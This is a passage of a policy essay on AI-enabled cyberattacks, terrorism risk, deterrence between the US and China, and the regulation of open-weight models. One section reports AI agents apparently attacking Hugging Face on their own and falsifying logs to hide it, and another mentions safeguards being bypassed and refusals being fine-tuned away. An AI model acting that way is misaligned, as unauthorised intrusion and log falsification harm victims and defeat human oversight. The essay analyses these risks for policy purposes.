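When *p* is small, a search by both sides mostly turns up flaws that the other has missed, so more searching gives attackers more to use. When *p* is large, the defenders have already found nearly everything the attackers can find. The turning point comes at *p* = 50%. The last column of the table changes one assumption, and supposes that each repair has an 8% chance of never reaching the system under attack:

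| Each side's chance of finding a given flaw | Attacker has a usable flaw, all repairs installed | Attacker has a usable flaw, 8% of repairs missing |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 39% | 39% |
| 20% | 83% | 83% |
| 50% | 94% | 96% |
| 90% | 61% | 81% |
| 99% | 9.5% | 60% |

If AI raised *p* from 5% to 50%, the attacker's chance would more than double. If it then raised *p* to 99%, the chance would fall below where it started, provided that everyone installed the repairs. The theory is compatible with both the present alarm and the hope that AI will eventually make software much safer. It doesn't predict how long the period of higher risk would last, and nobody has measured where today's software stands on this scale. The jump in disclosed vulnerabilities after Mythos suggests that many flaws were still undiscovered.

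If attackers and defenders use similar models, they will tend to find the same flaws. This helps whoever searches first, so early access is especially valuable to defenders. Unlike in the example, the supply of flaws never runs out, because programmers keep writing new code. AI could slow the shift in advantage towards defenders if it writes code with many flaws, or speed it up if it writes code with few.

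Attackers in 2026 seldom needed to discover flaws, which is the largest difference between the theory and what happened. They mostly used stolen passwords, old keys and systems that nobody had updated. Better bug-finding does not protect an organisation from the misuse of a key it should have replaced years earlier.

### Old systems

The last column of the table shows why unpatched systems matter so much. Even with perfect bug-finding, the attacker's chance levels off at about 57% if 8% of repairs are missing. The 8% comes from Verizon's estimate, given earlier, of the share of known and exploited flaws still open after a year. The share varies across real systems. A well-run bank may miss almost no repairs, while an old factory machine whose maker has gone out of business may receive none.

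Systems with old weaknesses used to have some protection because attackers were short of time. Suppose one organisation in twenty has the same old weakness. A team that can examine ten organisations has a 40% chance of finding at least one that is vulnerable. A team whose AI agents can examine 200 will find ten on average. Vulnerable organisations are therefore more likely to be found, even if their security has not changed.

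Published security patches can increase the danger for those who don't install them, because models can use the patches to develop attacks on unpatched software, as GLM-5.3 did with Firefox. The most exposed organisations often cannot easily update, such as hospitals with medical equipment that has to keep running. Most of the remedies are old, such as replacing equipment, separating fragile machines from the internet and using credentials that expire quickly. They require money and staff time, which AI does not necessarily provide.

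### What defenders can do with the same tools

Current attack agents generate a lot of detectable activity. By default, ARTEX does not hide what it does, and Google saw one sequence that produced 27 events in 23 seconds. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre says that these tools "trade stealth for speed", which makes them easier to detect, but warns that later versions may be stealthier.

Signs of an intrusion help defenders only if a person or program is watching for them. Suppose a company's security staff work eight hours a day from Monday to Friday. An intrusion that takes three hours and starts at a random time has a 67% chance of falling entirely outside working hours. One that takes three days will always overlap with them, because the longest gap, over the weekend, is only 64 hours. Faster attacks therefore give an advantage to organisations with round-the-clock monitoring, or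 with software that can suspend an account automatically. Large companies can pay for these more easily than schools can.

Defenders can use models to read logs, trace an intruder's steps and suggest repairs, and open-weight models have a particular advantage here. Hugging Face used them to defend itself during the July attack by OpenAI's agents. Philip Rathle of the software company Neo4j said it did so because it could not get access to sufficiently capable frontier models (Cybernews, *Open models promise cheaper AI. But can they keep it secure?*). Refusals can also leave defenders without a model's help, because someone investigating a break-in has to give the model malicious code and ask how it works, which can look much like preparing an attack.

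A victim that runs the model itself needs nobody's approval and can keep its logs private. The Hugging Face case is good evidence that this is useful in an emergency, but it is only one case, and the company has far more AI expertise than most victims. A hospital would probably need a security firm to run the model for it, and that firm could also get approved access to a closed model.

### From espionage to terrorism

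The cyberattack campaigns so far have mostly involved spying, theft and extortion. Their perpetrators gain little from general destruction, but a terrorist might want it. *Superintelligence Strategy*, a 2025 paper, argues that AI could increase the danger from terrorism by making it easier to develop biological weapons and to launch cyberattacks on critical infrastructure.

In October 2026, Harvard's Belfer Center published *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, a study by Casper, Kamachee, Weinstock and colleagues of how the first major attack of this kind might happen. The study counts an event as major if it causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. It ends with nine falsifiable predictions. Stephen Casper, who also led the work on open-weight safeguards described earlier, explained the main conclusions in Harvard Gazette's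 *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (2026).

The damage threshold is well within reach of a cyberattack. If someone had used the access to ConnectWise's customers to destroy data at all 2,250 of them, an average loss of about $444,000 each would have met the threshold. Storm-0940 did not get into most of those systems, and spies have no reason to destroy networks from which they want to keep collecting information.

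Casper expects the first major event to involve either an open-weight model or a closed model with poor safeguards. He considers the best current safeguards on closed models strong, though imperfect. His forecast is broad, since it covers every model except well-protected closed ones. If the first major event did involve a well-protected closed model, governments would learn that even the best safeguards were not enough. Casper says credible risks may be months or a year or two away, if they are not here already.

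He also forecasts, in a claim that is easier to check, that an open-weight model with the hacking ability of Anthropic's Mythos 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol might appear around Christmas 2026, since open-weight models usually trail closed ones by about six months. He expects this to disrupt cybersecurity temporarily. Six months is within the range of the estimates for cyber lag given earlier. But a model's arrival is much easier to predict than a terrorist's decision to use it, and this forecast supports his earlier one only if people with that motive also have the patience and organisation to carry out an attack.

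CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* expects AI's effects on terrorism to be "cumulative rather than revolutionary", with propaganda and recruitment among the most important uses. Interviews with 27 former members of Boko Haram, the Nigerian jihadist group, suggest that it has already used major frontier systems to improve its weapons, tactics and secrecy, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Terrorists Aren’t Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up*. None of those uses had reached the scale of a mass-casualty attack.

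The former fighters' accounts are hard to verify, and people may exaggerate how much a tool helped them. But the accounts are consistent with a test by the US Government Accountability Office, which reported in November 2026 that ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok had all produced workable plans for terrorist attacks when its investigators asked. All four are commercial services whose owners can monitor users, so better protection of closed models could still prevent some current misuse.

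## Stability between states

When hackers break into a country's ministries or hospitals, its government has to decide who was responsible and whether to retaliate. Widely available models could make that decision harder. Rapid progress in AI could also tempt a state to act before it falls behind, or to sabotage or steal a rival's models. These risks are still mostly theoretical, and there is no publicly known case of a state retaliating against the wrong country, or starting a war, because of AI.

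### Attribution and deterrence

Deterrence depends on attribution, or working out who carried out an attack. Investigators compare the tools, servers, working hours, language and targets in an attack with those of known groups. A tool that only one group has is strong evidence against that group, so attribution is harder when attackers use tools that anyone can download.

Suppose a hostile state carries out half of all serious attacks on a country and uses a certain tool in 80% of them. If other attackers use the tool in only 2% of theirs, finding it raises the probability that the state was responsible from 50% to about 98%:

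(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.02) ≈ 0.98

If someone publishes the tool and other attackers start using it in 60% of their attacks, the same discovery raises the probability that the hostile state was responsible to only 57%. A government that retaliated on this evidence would hit the wrong party 43% of the time. If it waited for better evidence, more attackers would go unpunished. The spread of capable models may also add attackers. If the hostile state's share of serious attacks fell from a half to a fifth, the probability that it was responsible would be only 25% after the same discovery.

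New attackers can also embolden existing ones. *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020) models how an attacker that becomes more aggressive draws suspicion away from the others, who then have less to fear. A criminal gang with a capable AI model could therefore weaken deterrence against a state that uses no AI.

Some attackers plant false evidence. Malware that disrupted the opening of the 2018 Winter Olympics in South Korea contained clues pointing to North Korean hackers, but the United States later charged Russian military intelligence officers. Language models probably make this easier, since they can write code or messages in another group's style.

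Jon Lindsay was more optimistic in *Tipping the Scales* (2015), arguing that attribution works best for the attacks that matter most. Breaking into a valuable, well-defended target takes longer and leaves more traces, and the victim has more reason to pay for a thorough investigation. Governments can also use intercepted messages and human sources, which don't depend on analyzing the attacker's software.

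The attacks of 2026 mostly support Lindsay. Anyone could download ARTEX, yet Microsoft and CrowdStrike named the groups behind two of the campaigns that used it. Investigators had evidence besides the tool, including transcripts of an operator giving instructions in Chinese. The South Korean case was less clear, because a government considering retaliation would need to know whether the suspected lone attacker had any link to the Chinese state.

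AI agents may also attack without being told to, as OpenAI's did at Hugging Face. Nearly 700 of them took part and tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs, according to *US, China plan AI incident channel*, a report by the American state broadcaster VOA. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. As an American ally, Australia had little reason to suspect a deliberate attack, but a Chinese ministry that found the same intruder might well have suspected one.

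### Acting before a rival gets ahead

War harms both sides, so in principle there is always a peaceful settlement that both would prefer. The political scientist James Fearon asked in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) why states sometimes fight anyway. One of his answers is the commitment problem, in which a state can't credibly promise that it will still keep a bargain after it becomes stronger.

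Suppose two states are in a dispute over something worth 100. Each has an even chance of winning a war, and war would cost each of them 10, so fighting now is worth 40 to each. One state expects its chance of winning to fall to 20% next year, when fighting would be worth only 10 to it. The other, rising state could offer it 45 permanently and keep 55, which would be better for both than war. But next year the rising state would have no reason to give up much more than 10. The declining state can foresee this, so it prefers to fight now unless the rising state can immediately hand over something worth at least 30.

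In general, if the state's chance of winning will fall from *p*₁ to *p*₂, the prize is worth *V*, and the rival can transfer at most *T* beforehand, fighting now is the better choice when

(*p*₁ − *p*₂) × *V* > *T*.

The cost of war doesn't affect the choice between fighting now and fighting later, because a later war would cost just as much. Robert Powell showed in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) that large, rapid shifts in power underlie several kinds of bargaining failure. Slow shifts are easier to manage. If the declining state's chance of winning fell by three percentage points a year for ten years, its rival could keep the peace by conceding something worth 3 each year.

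How well Fearon's argument applies to AI depends on how much leaders think an AI lead would shift the balance of power. After meeting China's president, Xi Jinping, in November 2026, President Trump told reporters "Whoever wins SI wins", according to Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026). SI, for "super intelligence", is his administration's term for AI. A Chinese leader who agreed with him and expected to lose would have the motive Fearon describes, even if both leaders were wrong about the technology.

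This seems unlikely to lead to open war. If the damage to each side were 60 instead of 10, fighting at even odds would be worth −10, and the declining state would do better to concede everything. Nuclear weapons make war this damaging. The United States was the only country to have them from 1945 to 1949, a much bigger lead than any company or country has in AI, and neither it nor the Soviet Union started a preventive war. Israel did bomb Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, but Iraq had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. Under this theory, limited, covert action against an AI project is therefore more likely than an invasion, unless a state fears that its rival's AI could disable its nuclear forces.

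The shift may also be slow. Jeffrey Ding, in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), argues that general-purpose technologies such as electricity change national power mainly as they spread through whole economies, which takes decades. If AI follows this pattern, states will have time to renegotiate, though a sudden advance in hacking or weapons would give them much less.

In *Known Unknowns* (2014), Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro argue that preventive war is mainly a danger when rivals have to guess what a state is building. A state often chooses whether to build up its power, and it may decide not to begin if its rivals can see the build-up and would attack to stop it.

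### Deterrence by sabotage

The best-known plan for stability between AI powers uses the threat of a preventive attack. It comes from Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. Their *Superintelligence Strategy* concerns superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all mental tasks. The argument runs as follows:

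1. A state that builds superintelligence will either keep control of it or lose control.
2. If the state keeps control, it can undermine its rivals' security. If it loses control, every state is in danger.
3. Rivals therefore have reason to stop the project in either case.
4. They have the means, because AI projects depend on data centres, power supplies and staff that are open to attack.
5. A state that knows this will hold back from a bid for dominance, so the threat may be enough.

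Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Their ladder of escalation starts with spying and moves on to covert sabotage, such as tampering with training data or weights. It continues with open cyberattacks on cooling or power systems, then physical strikes on data centres, and ends with wider hostilities. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes a similar world as a possible default and adds attacks on the chip supply. It notes that states might police themselves without anyone attacking.

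The plan works only if rivals can see a dangerous project in time and tell it from an ordinary commercial service. Data centres also have to remain vulnerable, which Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect because burying the largest ones would take years, cost a great deal and still leave them open to hackers and disloyal staff. Both sides need to know which projects would provoke an attack and how far it would go, so that neither mistakes limited sabotage for the start of a war. Finally, the technology has to stay with states that respond rationally to threats.

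Critics at three research organisations, MIRI, RAND and IAPS, have questioned whether rivals could observe each other's progress, where the red lines would be, and how attacks would escalate, according to Longterm Wiki's *MAIM (Mutually Assured AI Malfunction)*. They also doubt the comparison with nuclear deterrence, and I think they are right. Nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation for an attack that is hard to miss, whereas deterrence by sabotage requires a state to strike first, based on its own judgement of a rival's research.

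Jason Ross Arnold's *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) examines how hard it is for states to observe their rivals' AI progress. Satellites can detect data centres but not better training methods. DeepSeek's R1 surprised many American observers in January 2025 even though the company had published its work.

False alarms may be the greater danger. Suppose an intelligence agency watches 20 large AI projects, one of which is close to superintelligence. The agency has a 90% chance of flagging that project and a 10% chance of wrongly flagging each of the others. On average it flags 0.9 dangerous projects and 1.9 harmless ones, so about two-thirds of its alarms are false. If a government attacked after every alarm, most of its targets would be harmless.

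Sabotage may also only delay a project. The Stuxnet computer worm is thought to have destroyed about 1,000 of Iran's centrifuges around 2010, but Iran replaced them and kept enriching uranium. An AI developer can restart a damaged training run from a saved copy. If the developer mistakes covert sabotage for a software fault, it will repair the fault and carry on, undeterred. If it recognises the sabotage, its government may feel obliged to respond. A missile strike on an American or Chinese data centre would be an attack on the territory of a nuclear power, which might not believe assurances that the attacker would stop there.

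Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that capable states would probably threaten sabotage anyway if they saw a rival's project as an imminent threat to their survival. They see the practical task as adding measures that make those threats stabilising. This is a good answer to people who think states could decline to adopt the doctrine, but a weaker one to doubts about whether the doctrine would work, because states that are willing to sabotage each other but have no agreed red lines might do so repeatedly. No state is publicly known to have sabotaged a rival's frontier training run, so neither side of this dispute has much evidence.

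### What published weights do to the threat

Once a model with a dangerous ability is public, sabotage can no longer remove that ability from the world. Destroying a data centre doesn't destroy the copies that people elsewhere have already downloaded, and even Kimi K3's weights fit on an ordinary external disk. Sabotage can still stop a rival from finishing a more capable model, or reduce the number of copies a rival can run, since the weights are useless without chips.

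Published weights also reduce what a successful attack achieves. If saboteurs corrupted every copy of a state's best model, the state's developers could start again from an open-weight model. At the present lag between open and closed models, that would set them back about four months in general abilities. An attacker who wanted a longer delay would have to destroy chips or kill researchers, which is far more likely to start a war.

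The number of projects to watch could also grow, because a developer that starts from a strong public model needs less money and time to reach the frontier. An agency with a 90% chance of spotting any one dangerous project in time would spot both of two projects only 81% of the time, and all of ten only 35% of the time. This assumes that each project is equally easy to hide, but smaller ones are probably harder to find.

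Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang acknowledge that nobody can reverse the release of model weights, and they combine deterrence with measures to keep dangerous capabilities from terrorists. Their plan is also more likely to work if superintelligence requires data centres so large that only a few states can build them. If a small group could build superintelligence with a public model and rented chips, threats between governments would do little to stop that group.

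### The theft in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a fictional scenario from the AI Futures Project, describes how stolen weights could cause a crisis. Early in 2027, the leading American AI company, OpenBrain, has a model, Agent-2, that is slightly worse at hacking than the best humans, but the company can run thousands of copies at once. OpenBrain demonstrates Agent-2 to American officials. China's leaders recognise its importance and order their spies to steal it.

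The thieves use an insider's access to copy the weights from OpenBrain's servers. An AI monitoring network traffic detects an unusual transfer, and the company informs the White House, but the weights have already been stolen. The president orders cyberattacks on DeepCent, China's leading AI company. The attacks do little immediate damage because China has moved much of its computing power to a single, heavily protected site and cut it off from outside networks. Both countries reposition military forces around Taiwan, and American military and intelligence staff join OpenBrain's security team.

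The theft doesn't lead directly to war. OpenBrain soon builds better models, and DeepCent, which has less computing power, falls behind again. But China stays close enough to frighten American leaders. Later in the year, OpenBrain's researchers find evidence that their newest AI is working against them, and officials worry that a pause would let China catch up. The scenario then has two endings, one in which the company carries on and the AI eventually wipes out humanity, and another in which the company slows down and regains control.

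In this story, the theft does most of its harm by making the leader hurry. This fits the race model described earlier, in which a smaller lead leaves less room for precautions. The failed retaliation also illustrates a weakness in deterrence by sabotage, since a state that fears an attack can prepare for it. But Kokotajlo and colleagues invented these events, so the scenario is not evidence of what would happen. It also depends heavily on OpenBrain noticing the theft at once, which a real victim might not do.

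*America's Endangered AI* (2026), a *Foreign Affairs* essay reposted by QOSHE, proposes that Washington declare in advance that it will treat large-scale theft of AI intellectual property as a "strategic attack". It would respond with economic sanctions, prosecutions and, if necessary, cyberattacks that disrupt the adversary's infrastructure. A clear threat might deter some thieves. But if it was uncertain who was responsible for a theft, the president would have to retaliate anyway or lose credibility. The essay also doesn't specify how much theft would count as large-scale.

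The record suggests that theft alone seldom starts an international crisis. The essay cites research by Harvard and Berkeley that catalogued more than 300 severe cases of Chinese cyber-espionage and intellectual property theft between 1995 and 2024. None led to armed conflict between China and the United States. This is only partly reassuring, because a stolen frontier model might be worth much more than anything in that catalogue.

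The nearest test in 2026 was the dispute over distillation. Seventeen days after American agencies accused six Chinese companies of it, Trump and Xi agreed to hold talks on AI. Distillation is less serious than stealing weights, and both governments wanted a successful summit for other reasons. The agreement is still evidence that the two countries can keep an AI dispute separate from the rest of their relationship.

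### The case that diffusion calms rivals

If rivals can copy an advance within months, nobody gets a lasting advantage from it. In the bargaining example, the declining state wanted to fight because its chance of winning was about to fall by 30 points. If copying limited the fall to five points, its rival could keep the peace by handing over something worth 5 instead of 30. Armed forces usually take years to adopt new technology, so a follower four months behind can reasonably hope to catch up before the leader turns a new model into military power.

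Openness also reduces guesswork about what rivals can do. American and British testers could examine Kimi K3 without spying on anyone, and a Chinese institute can do the same with an American open-weight model. Each side learns the minimum its rival is capable of, although the rival may have a better model in private. A state also has less reason to sabotage a project if it expects to get the results for free.

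Kenneth Waltz made a similar case for nuclear weapons in *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons: More May Be Better* (1981). He argued that states with nuclear weapons become more cautious, and that a gradual spread would be safer than either a rapid spread or none. Scott Sagan replied that military organisations have accidents and don't always act in the state's interests. Sagan's objection is stronger for AI, because AI spreads to companies and private individuals as well as governments. Waltz's argument also depends on the threat of retaliation, which is hard to direct at an anonymous group with no cities.

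A small gap in AI capability can also encourage rivalry. According to VOA, Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former National Security Council official, said the United States is ahead but China is close enough to believe it can catch up, which makes cooperation harder. A state that is four months behind may prefer to keep competing, though it might accept rules if it had no hope of winning. Diffusion therefore probably reduces the chance of a preventive attack but makes a race more likely.

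In *Red Lines*, a CNAS report on Chinese AI, Remler (2026) objects to judging the danger of a country's AI by how it compares with a rival's. He argues that a Chinese system that can run a cyber campaign by itself threatens American security whether or not an American system is better. He is right about attacks on hospitals and power grids, but the comparison matters more for preventive war, which depends on what each state expects to gain or lose.

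Smaller states benefit from diffusion because open weights make them less dependent on foreign companies. Remler, a former head of AI policy in a State Department office, argues that Chinese open-weight models create a new dependence. He says they bring security weaknesses and the Chinese Communist Party's political views into foreign systems, and their low prices make other countries reliant on Chinese suppliers. He cites a finding that agents based on DeepSeek's models were 12 times as likely as those based on American models to follow malicious instructions.

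I don't think this objection defeats the case for independence, though it is a serious one against careless adoption. Beijing can't cut off a country that runs its own copy of a model, and that country can test the model, retrain it or replace it. Chips are a bigger obstacle. The United States tightened restrictions on remote access to advanced chips on 16 November, and Trump said that week that he would not let American companies build data centres overseas, so a small state may own a capable model and still need a larger state's permission to run it at scale.

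### The American-Chinese talks

At the September summit, the United States and China set up a dialogue about the risks and benefits of AI and agreed to create a channel for reporting incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official statements, which match closely except that the American one refers to "Super Intelligence". The White House said the next exchange would take place by November. The two countries also agreed to speed up work on communication between their armed forces in a crisis, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

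The channel addresses the difficulty of attributing attacks. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said before the summit that the two sides had discussed rogue agents and cyberattacks by non-state groups, according to the Arabic news site Arab48. In both cases, a government might wrongly blame the country an attack came from. A quick warning that a company had lost control of an agent could prevent this.

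Two months later, on 17 November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that public statements still did not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and that the two would then need a common threshold for telling each other. He thought an agent's unauthorised access to computers in either country was a likely trigger. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, who also spoke to VOA, expected a higher bar, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

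Bessent set out the American aims on 10 November, saying he expected the United States and China to share methods of testing advanced models before release and of keeping people in command of them, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). When Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi called for closer coordination against AI safety risks and said that AI must always remain under human control, Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reported. The Chinese account included a promise of more cooperation on AI, but neither side announced a major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. Public accounts describe the leaders' meeting but no separate session of the AI dialogue.

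The next day, Bessent described the most specific result in an interview quoted in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He said the leaders had agreed that people should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes. He also gave a narrower version, that no "major military operation" should begin without a human being, which could leave out most cyber operations. Joe Biden and Xi had already agreed in 2024 that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Bessent's version would go further, but Xi's published remarks mention only human control in general, and neither government has explained how it would check the other's compliance.

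The channel will probably work best for accidents involving closed models. If an American company's agent broke into a Chinese network, the company could find the records and the US government could pass them to Beijing. If an unknown person used a downloaded Chinese model to attack an American hospital, Beijing might have no records to share. It could deny responsibility, but a guilty government would do the same, so the denial alone would be weak evidence of innocence.

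## Enforcing safety rules once models have spread

A government can take a developer to court much more easily than it can find an unknown person with a private copy of the model. The supply chain between them has a few chokepoints, where there are few enough actors for an authority to realistically supervise.

### Five chokepoints

| Chokepoint | What a rule can require | What remains once weights are public |
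|---|---|---|
| Developer | Tests, reports, secure storage, delay or refusal of a release | Penalties for the release, and rules for the next model |
| Hosting site | Removal of a file, identity checks before a download | Less convenient copying |
| Cloud provider | Customer checks, records, refusal of service | The same powers, over people who rent computing |
| Chip supplier | Limits on who may buy chips, and how many | Limits on how many copies a holder can run |
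| User | Punishment or compensation for harm | The same, if someone can find the user |

Developers are the easiest to regulate because few companies train frontier models, and regulators can require them to test a model, share the results and wait for a decision before releasing it. After a company has published the weights, a court can still fine it but can't recall the copies others have downloaded.

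Most people download open-weight models from a few websites, above all Hugging Face. A site can remove a model or ask users for identification before they download it. After its first Llama model leaked, Meta sent copyright notices in March 2023 to sites that carried the weights or tools for downloading them, but people kept sharing the file directly between their own computers. Removal still deters casual users but does little against a determined attacker, and a site may not recognise a dangerous model that someone has renamed and slightly altered.

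Cloud companies know who pays them and how many chips each customer rents. In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed requiring these companies to verify foreign customers' identities and report large training runs, but the Biden administration left office without finishing the rule. Such checks are better suited to detecting the training of new models than the use of existing ones. Running Kimi K3 takes at least eight top data-centre chips, so if a rule covered only customers who rent 1,000 chips or more, an attacker could run up to 124 copies without triggering it. Lowering the threshold to eight chips would cover many ordinary businesses, and the cloud company would still have to read their work to find out what they were doing.

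Chips are the narrowest chokepoint because one Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the most advanced ones, and TSMC in Taiwan manufactures most of them. The United States restricted chip sales to China on 7 October 2022 and tightened the rules a year later (Shivam, 2026, *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*). The restrictions have probably limited Chinese training. ChinaTalk, citing Epoch AI, put the largest Chinese training runs at roughly 2 × 10²⁵ calculations as of October 2026 and described China as still short of computing power. Even so, Chinese open-weight models trail the frontier by only months.

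Once weights are public, chip controls affect how many copies of a model a holder can run. A state with 10,000 suitable chips could run 1,250 copies of Kimi K3, while with 1,000 it could run 125. That reduction would matter if the state wanted to attack thousands of networks at once, but chip controls would make little difference to a gang that needs only one copy.

### How European and American laws treat open models

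The EU's AI Act requires every developer of a general-purpose model to have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Developers must also keep technical documents for regulators and give information to companies that build on the model, but the Act waives these last two duties for open models without "systemic risk". To qualify, the developer must publish the weights and details of the architecture, under a licence that lets anyone use, change and share the model. Constantin (2026), in *Qwen4's architecture is here early, firing 6B parameters out of 125B*, therefore considers the licence of one Alibaba model more important under the Act than its design.

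The waiver does not cover models that pose systemic risk. The Act presumes such risk when training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, and the European Commission can add other models to the category. Developers of these models, open or closed, must test them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the weights from theft. Protecting the weights from theft has little point once they are published, but the other duties still apply.

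The Act covers foreign companies that offer models in the EU. The Commission can fine them up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, under powers scheduled to begin in August 2026. It can also order a developer to withdraw or recall a model. Withdrawal could stop European companies from offering the model, but a recall wouldn't remove private copies.

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, has applied since January 2026. It covers developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations, but most of its duties apply only to those with over $500 million in annual revenue. These large developers must publish a safety framework and describe their risk assessments when they release a model. All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents to the state, usually within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also targets developers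 with more than $500 million in revenue and requires them to report an incident within 72 hours. Illinois also has a frontier law.

California makes no general exception for open weights, but its threshold has a similar effect. A model trained with 2 × 10²⁵ calculations is in the EU's higher category but used only a fifth of the computation needed to fall under California's law. If ChinaTalk's figure is right, the leading Chinese open-weight models were therefore outside the California law in October, regardless of their hacking ability. California's penalties are also small. For a company with annual revenue of $20 billion, the maximum of $1 million per violation is 0.005% of revenue, while the EU could fine it $600 million.

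### Who answers for a modified copy

Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, someone who modifies a model takes on a developer's duties for the change only if it uses more than about a third of the computing power used to train the original. Removing a model's refusals takes far less. Training needs roughly six calculations per active weight per token, so fine-tuning a model with 40 billion active weights on 300 million tokens takes about 7 × 10¹⁹ calculations. If the original training took 10²⁵ calculations, the threshold is about 46,000 times the amount used for fine-tuning.

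A person can thus turn a safe model into a dangerous one without becoming its developer under the Act. The rule has a sensible purpose, since thousands of small businesses fine-tune models and could not carry out the tests the Act requires of large companies. But computing power is a poor measure of how much a modification changes the risk.

Liability law fills part of the gap. The EU's revised product liability rules apply to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. They cover software, and anyone who substantially modifies a product and then supplies it counts as its manufacturer. They exclude free software supplied outside a commercial activity, so many hobbyists who share altered models are exempt. A 2025 California law prevents people who developed, modified or used an AI system from escaping liability by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. It doesn't settle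 how to divide blame between a company that published weights and a stranger who altered them, and courts have rarely had to decide this.

### The American order against Anthropic

A government can tightly restrict the use of a closed model. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign person could use its Mythos and Fable models. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the requirement applied worldwide and even to Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. An American company had reportedly told senior officials that researchers could bypass the models' safeguards and use the models to find unknown software flaws and write working attacks.

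Anthropic had no way to check each user's nationality in real time, so it switched off Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 for all customers. On 26 June, a second letter allowed certain trusted partners, their foreign staff and Anthropic's own foreign employees to use Mythos 5, but made no such exemption for Fable 5. Anthropic then provided Mythos 5 to American organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure. The Commerce Department withdrew the whole order on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5*.

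The order rested on untested law. It cited one provision on emerging technologies and another on military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia, yet it applied to every foreigner in every country. It also treated remote use of a model as an export, although the department had said in advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using cloud software was not an export if the customer received no code. Congress was then considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests legislators doubted the department already had it. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order, but the order's withdrawal after 18 days probably left the court little to decide.

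The June order was very effective because one company controlled every copy of the models, but it was much broader than the danger warranted. CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma* describes how officials can control too little and let adversaries gain military capabilities, or control too much and create other risks. In a sense, the order did both, since American users lost access to the models along with foreign users, while anyone abroad could still use an open-weight model.

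The day after the order, Z.ai released GLM-5.2 under a licence that allows almost any use. The model was about four months behind the most advanced models at hacking, and the US government had no comparable way to switch it off. The order is unlikely to have prompted Z.ai, because a company can't prepare such a release overnight, though an article in Lawfare calls the release the market's reply. Z.ai could still use the timing to advertise a model that was available across borders.

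### Why published weights escape American export law

American export rules generally don't apply to technology or software that is "published", meaning available to the public without limits on further distribution. The Biden administration kept this principle in January 2025, when its AI Diffusion Rule placed the weights of some advanced closed models under export control. A company might have needed a licence to send its weights to a foreign customer, but not to publish them on the internet. The Trump administration chose not to enforce the rule.

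The exemption protects scientists and programmers who share their work, and removing it for AI models would probably lead to a constitutional challenge. When the government tried to control the export of encryption software in the 1990s, the mathematician Daniel Bernstein argued in court that publishing his code was protected speech. A trial court and an appeals court agreed with him, although the appeals court later withdrew its opinion to rehear the case. Courts have not decided whether the same argument covers a model's weights, which are numbers that no one can read.

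A new American rule restricting exports would also do nothing about models that were never in the United States, such as Kimi K3, which came from Beijing. Washington could instead restrict the use of foreign models at home. An article in Tech Policy Press reports that officials had suggested export controls and other restrictions on Chinese open models in retaliation for alleged distillation, which led to an industry campaign against the restrictions. The article opposes a ban but argues that developers of open models should have the same duty to reduce foreseeable risks as other developers. This is more reasonable than a ban, though it leaves open how an American regulator would impose that duty on a company in Beijing.

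Critics and supporters of export controls both see limits to what the controls can do about open models. An article in Just Security argues that such controls would be porous, and recommends deciding how to release each model according to its risk. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, accepts that developers lose control of a model once they publish it, but thinks controls can work at the right chokepoints. Cloud services are one possible chokepoint. Z.ai, for example, offers its models through Amazon's cloud service, and the US government could probably stop Amazon from hosting them. That would inconvenience businesses more than attackers, who can run the models elsewhere.

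### China's draft controls

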